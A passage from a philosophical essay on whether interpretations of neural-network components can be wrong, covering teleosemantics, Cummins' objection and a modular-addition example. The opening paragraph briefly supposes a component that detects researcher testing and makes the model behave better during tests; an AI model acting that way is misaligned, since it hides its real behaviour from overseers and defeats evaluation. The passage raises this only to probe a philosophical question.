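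The proposal is harder to apply to components that do something nobody wanted. Suppose a component detects when researchers are testing a model and makes the model behave better during the test. If this doesn't serve the purpose people deploy the model for, then under the proposal the component has no deployment function and can't misrepresent anything. But researchers would want to know if it sometimes mistook ordinary use for a test. In this case, it would be more useful to look at the component's training history or at what it leads the model to do.

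### Interpretations with the same structure

Cummins argued that requiring states to have a function wouldn't help us choose between interpretations with the same structure. If we require the system to use a state in its own computation, the output of one step must be the input to another. That gives us a larger computation, which also has several interpretations. Appealing to something outside the computation, such as natural selection, doesn't help either, because selection acts only on a system's physical structure. The robot that picks up rubbish has the same physical states whether we take them to represent rubbish or numbers, so whatever kept it in service can't give us a reason to prefer either reading.

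The best reply is that the robot stayed in service because it picked up actual rubbish, while numbers had no effect on what happened to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a form of teleosemantics in which the structural match that counts is the one a system is supposed to exploit. Selection acts only on physical structure, but we have to mention rubbish to explain why the robot has that structure. For the same reason, we can say that a frog's states represent food and not a set of numbers with a matching structure.

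This reply works only when the rival readings refer to things that affected the system's history differently. It doesn't help us choose between *horse* and *what a labeller would call a horse* if the two always coincided in training. It also doesn't help with the modular addition network, where we can read a point on a circle as either a number or a rotation, because numbers and rotations aren't the kind of thing that could have affected the network's training.

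Choosing between two interpretations with the same structure, though, may not affect whether the network is wrong. In arithmetic that starts again from zero at 113, the sum of 112 and 5 is 4. If the network answers 7, it is wrong about a sum on one reading and about a rotation on the other. Every step in one reading has a counterpart in the other, so the network is wrong on one exactly when it is wrong on the other. *Horse* and *horse or cow at night* don't have the same structure in this sense, so choosing between them can change whether the network has made a mistake.
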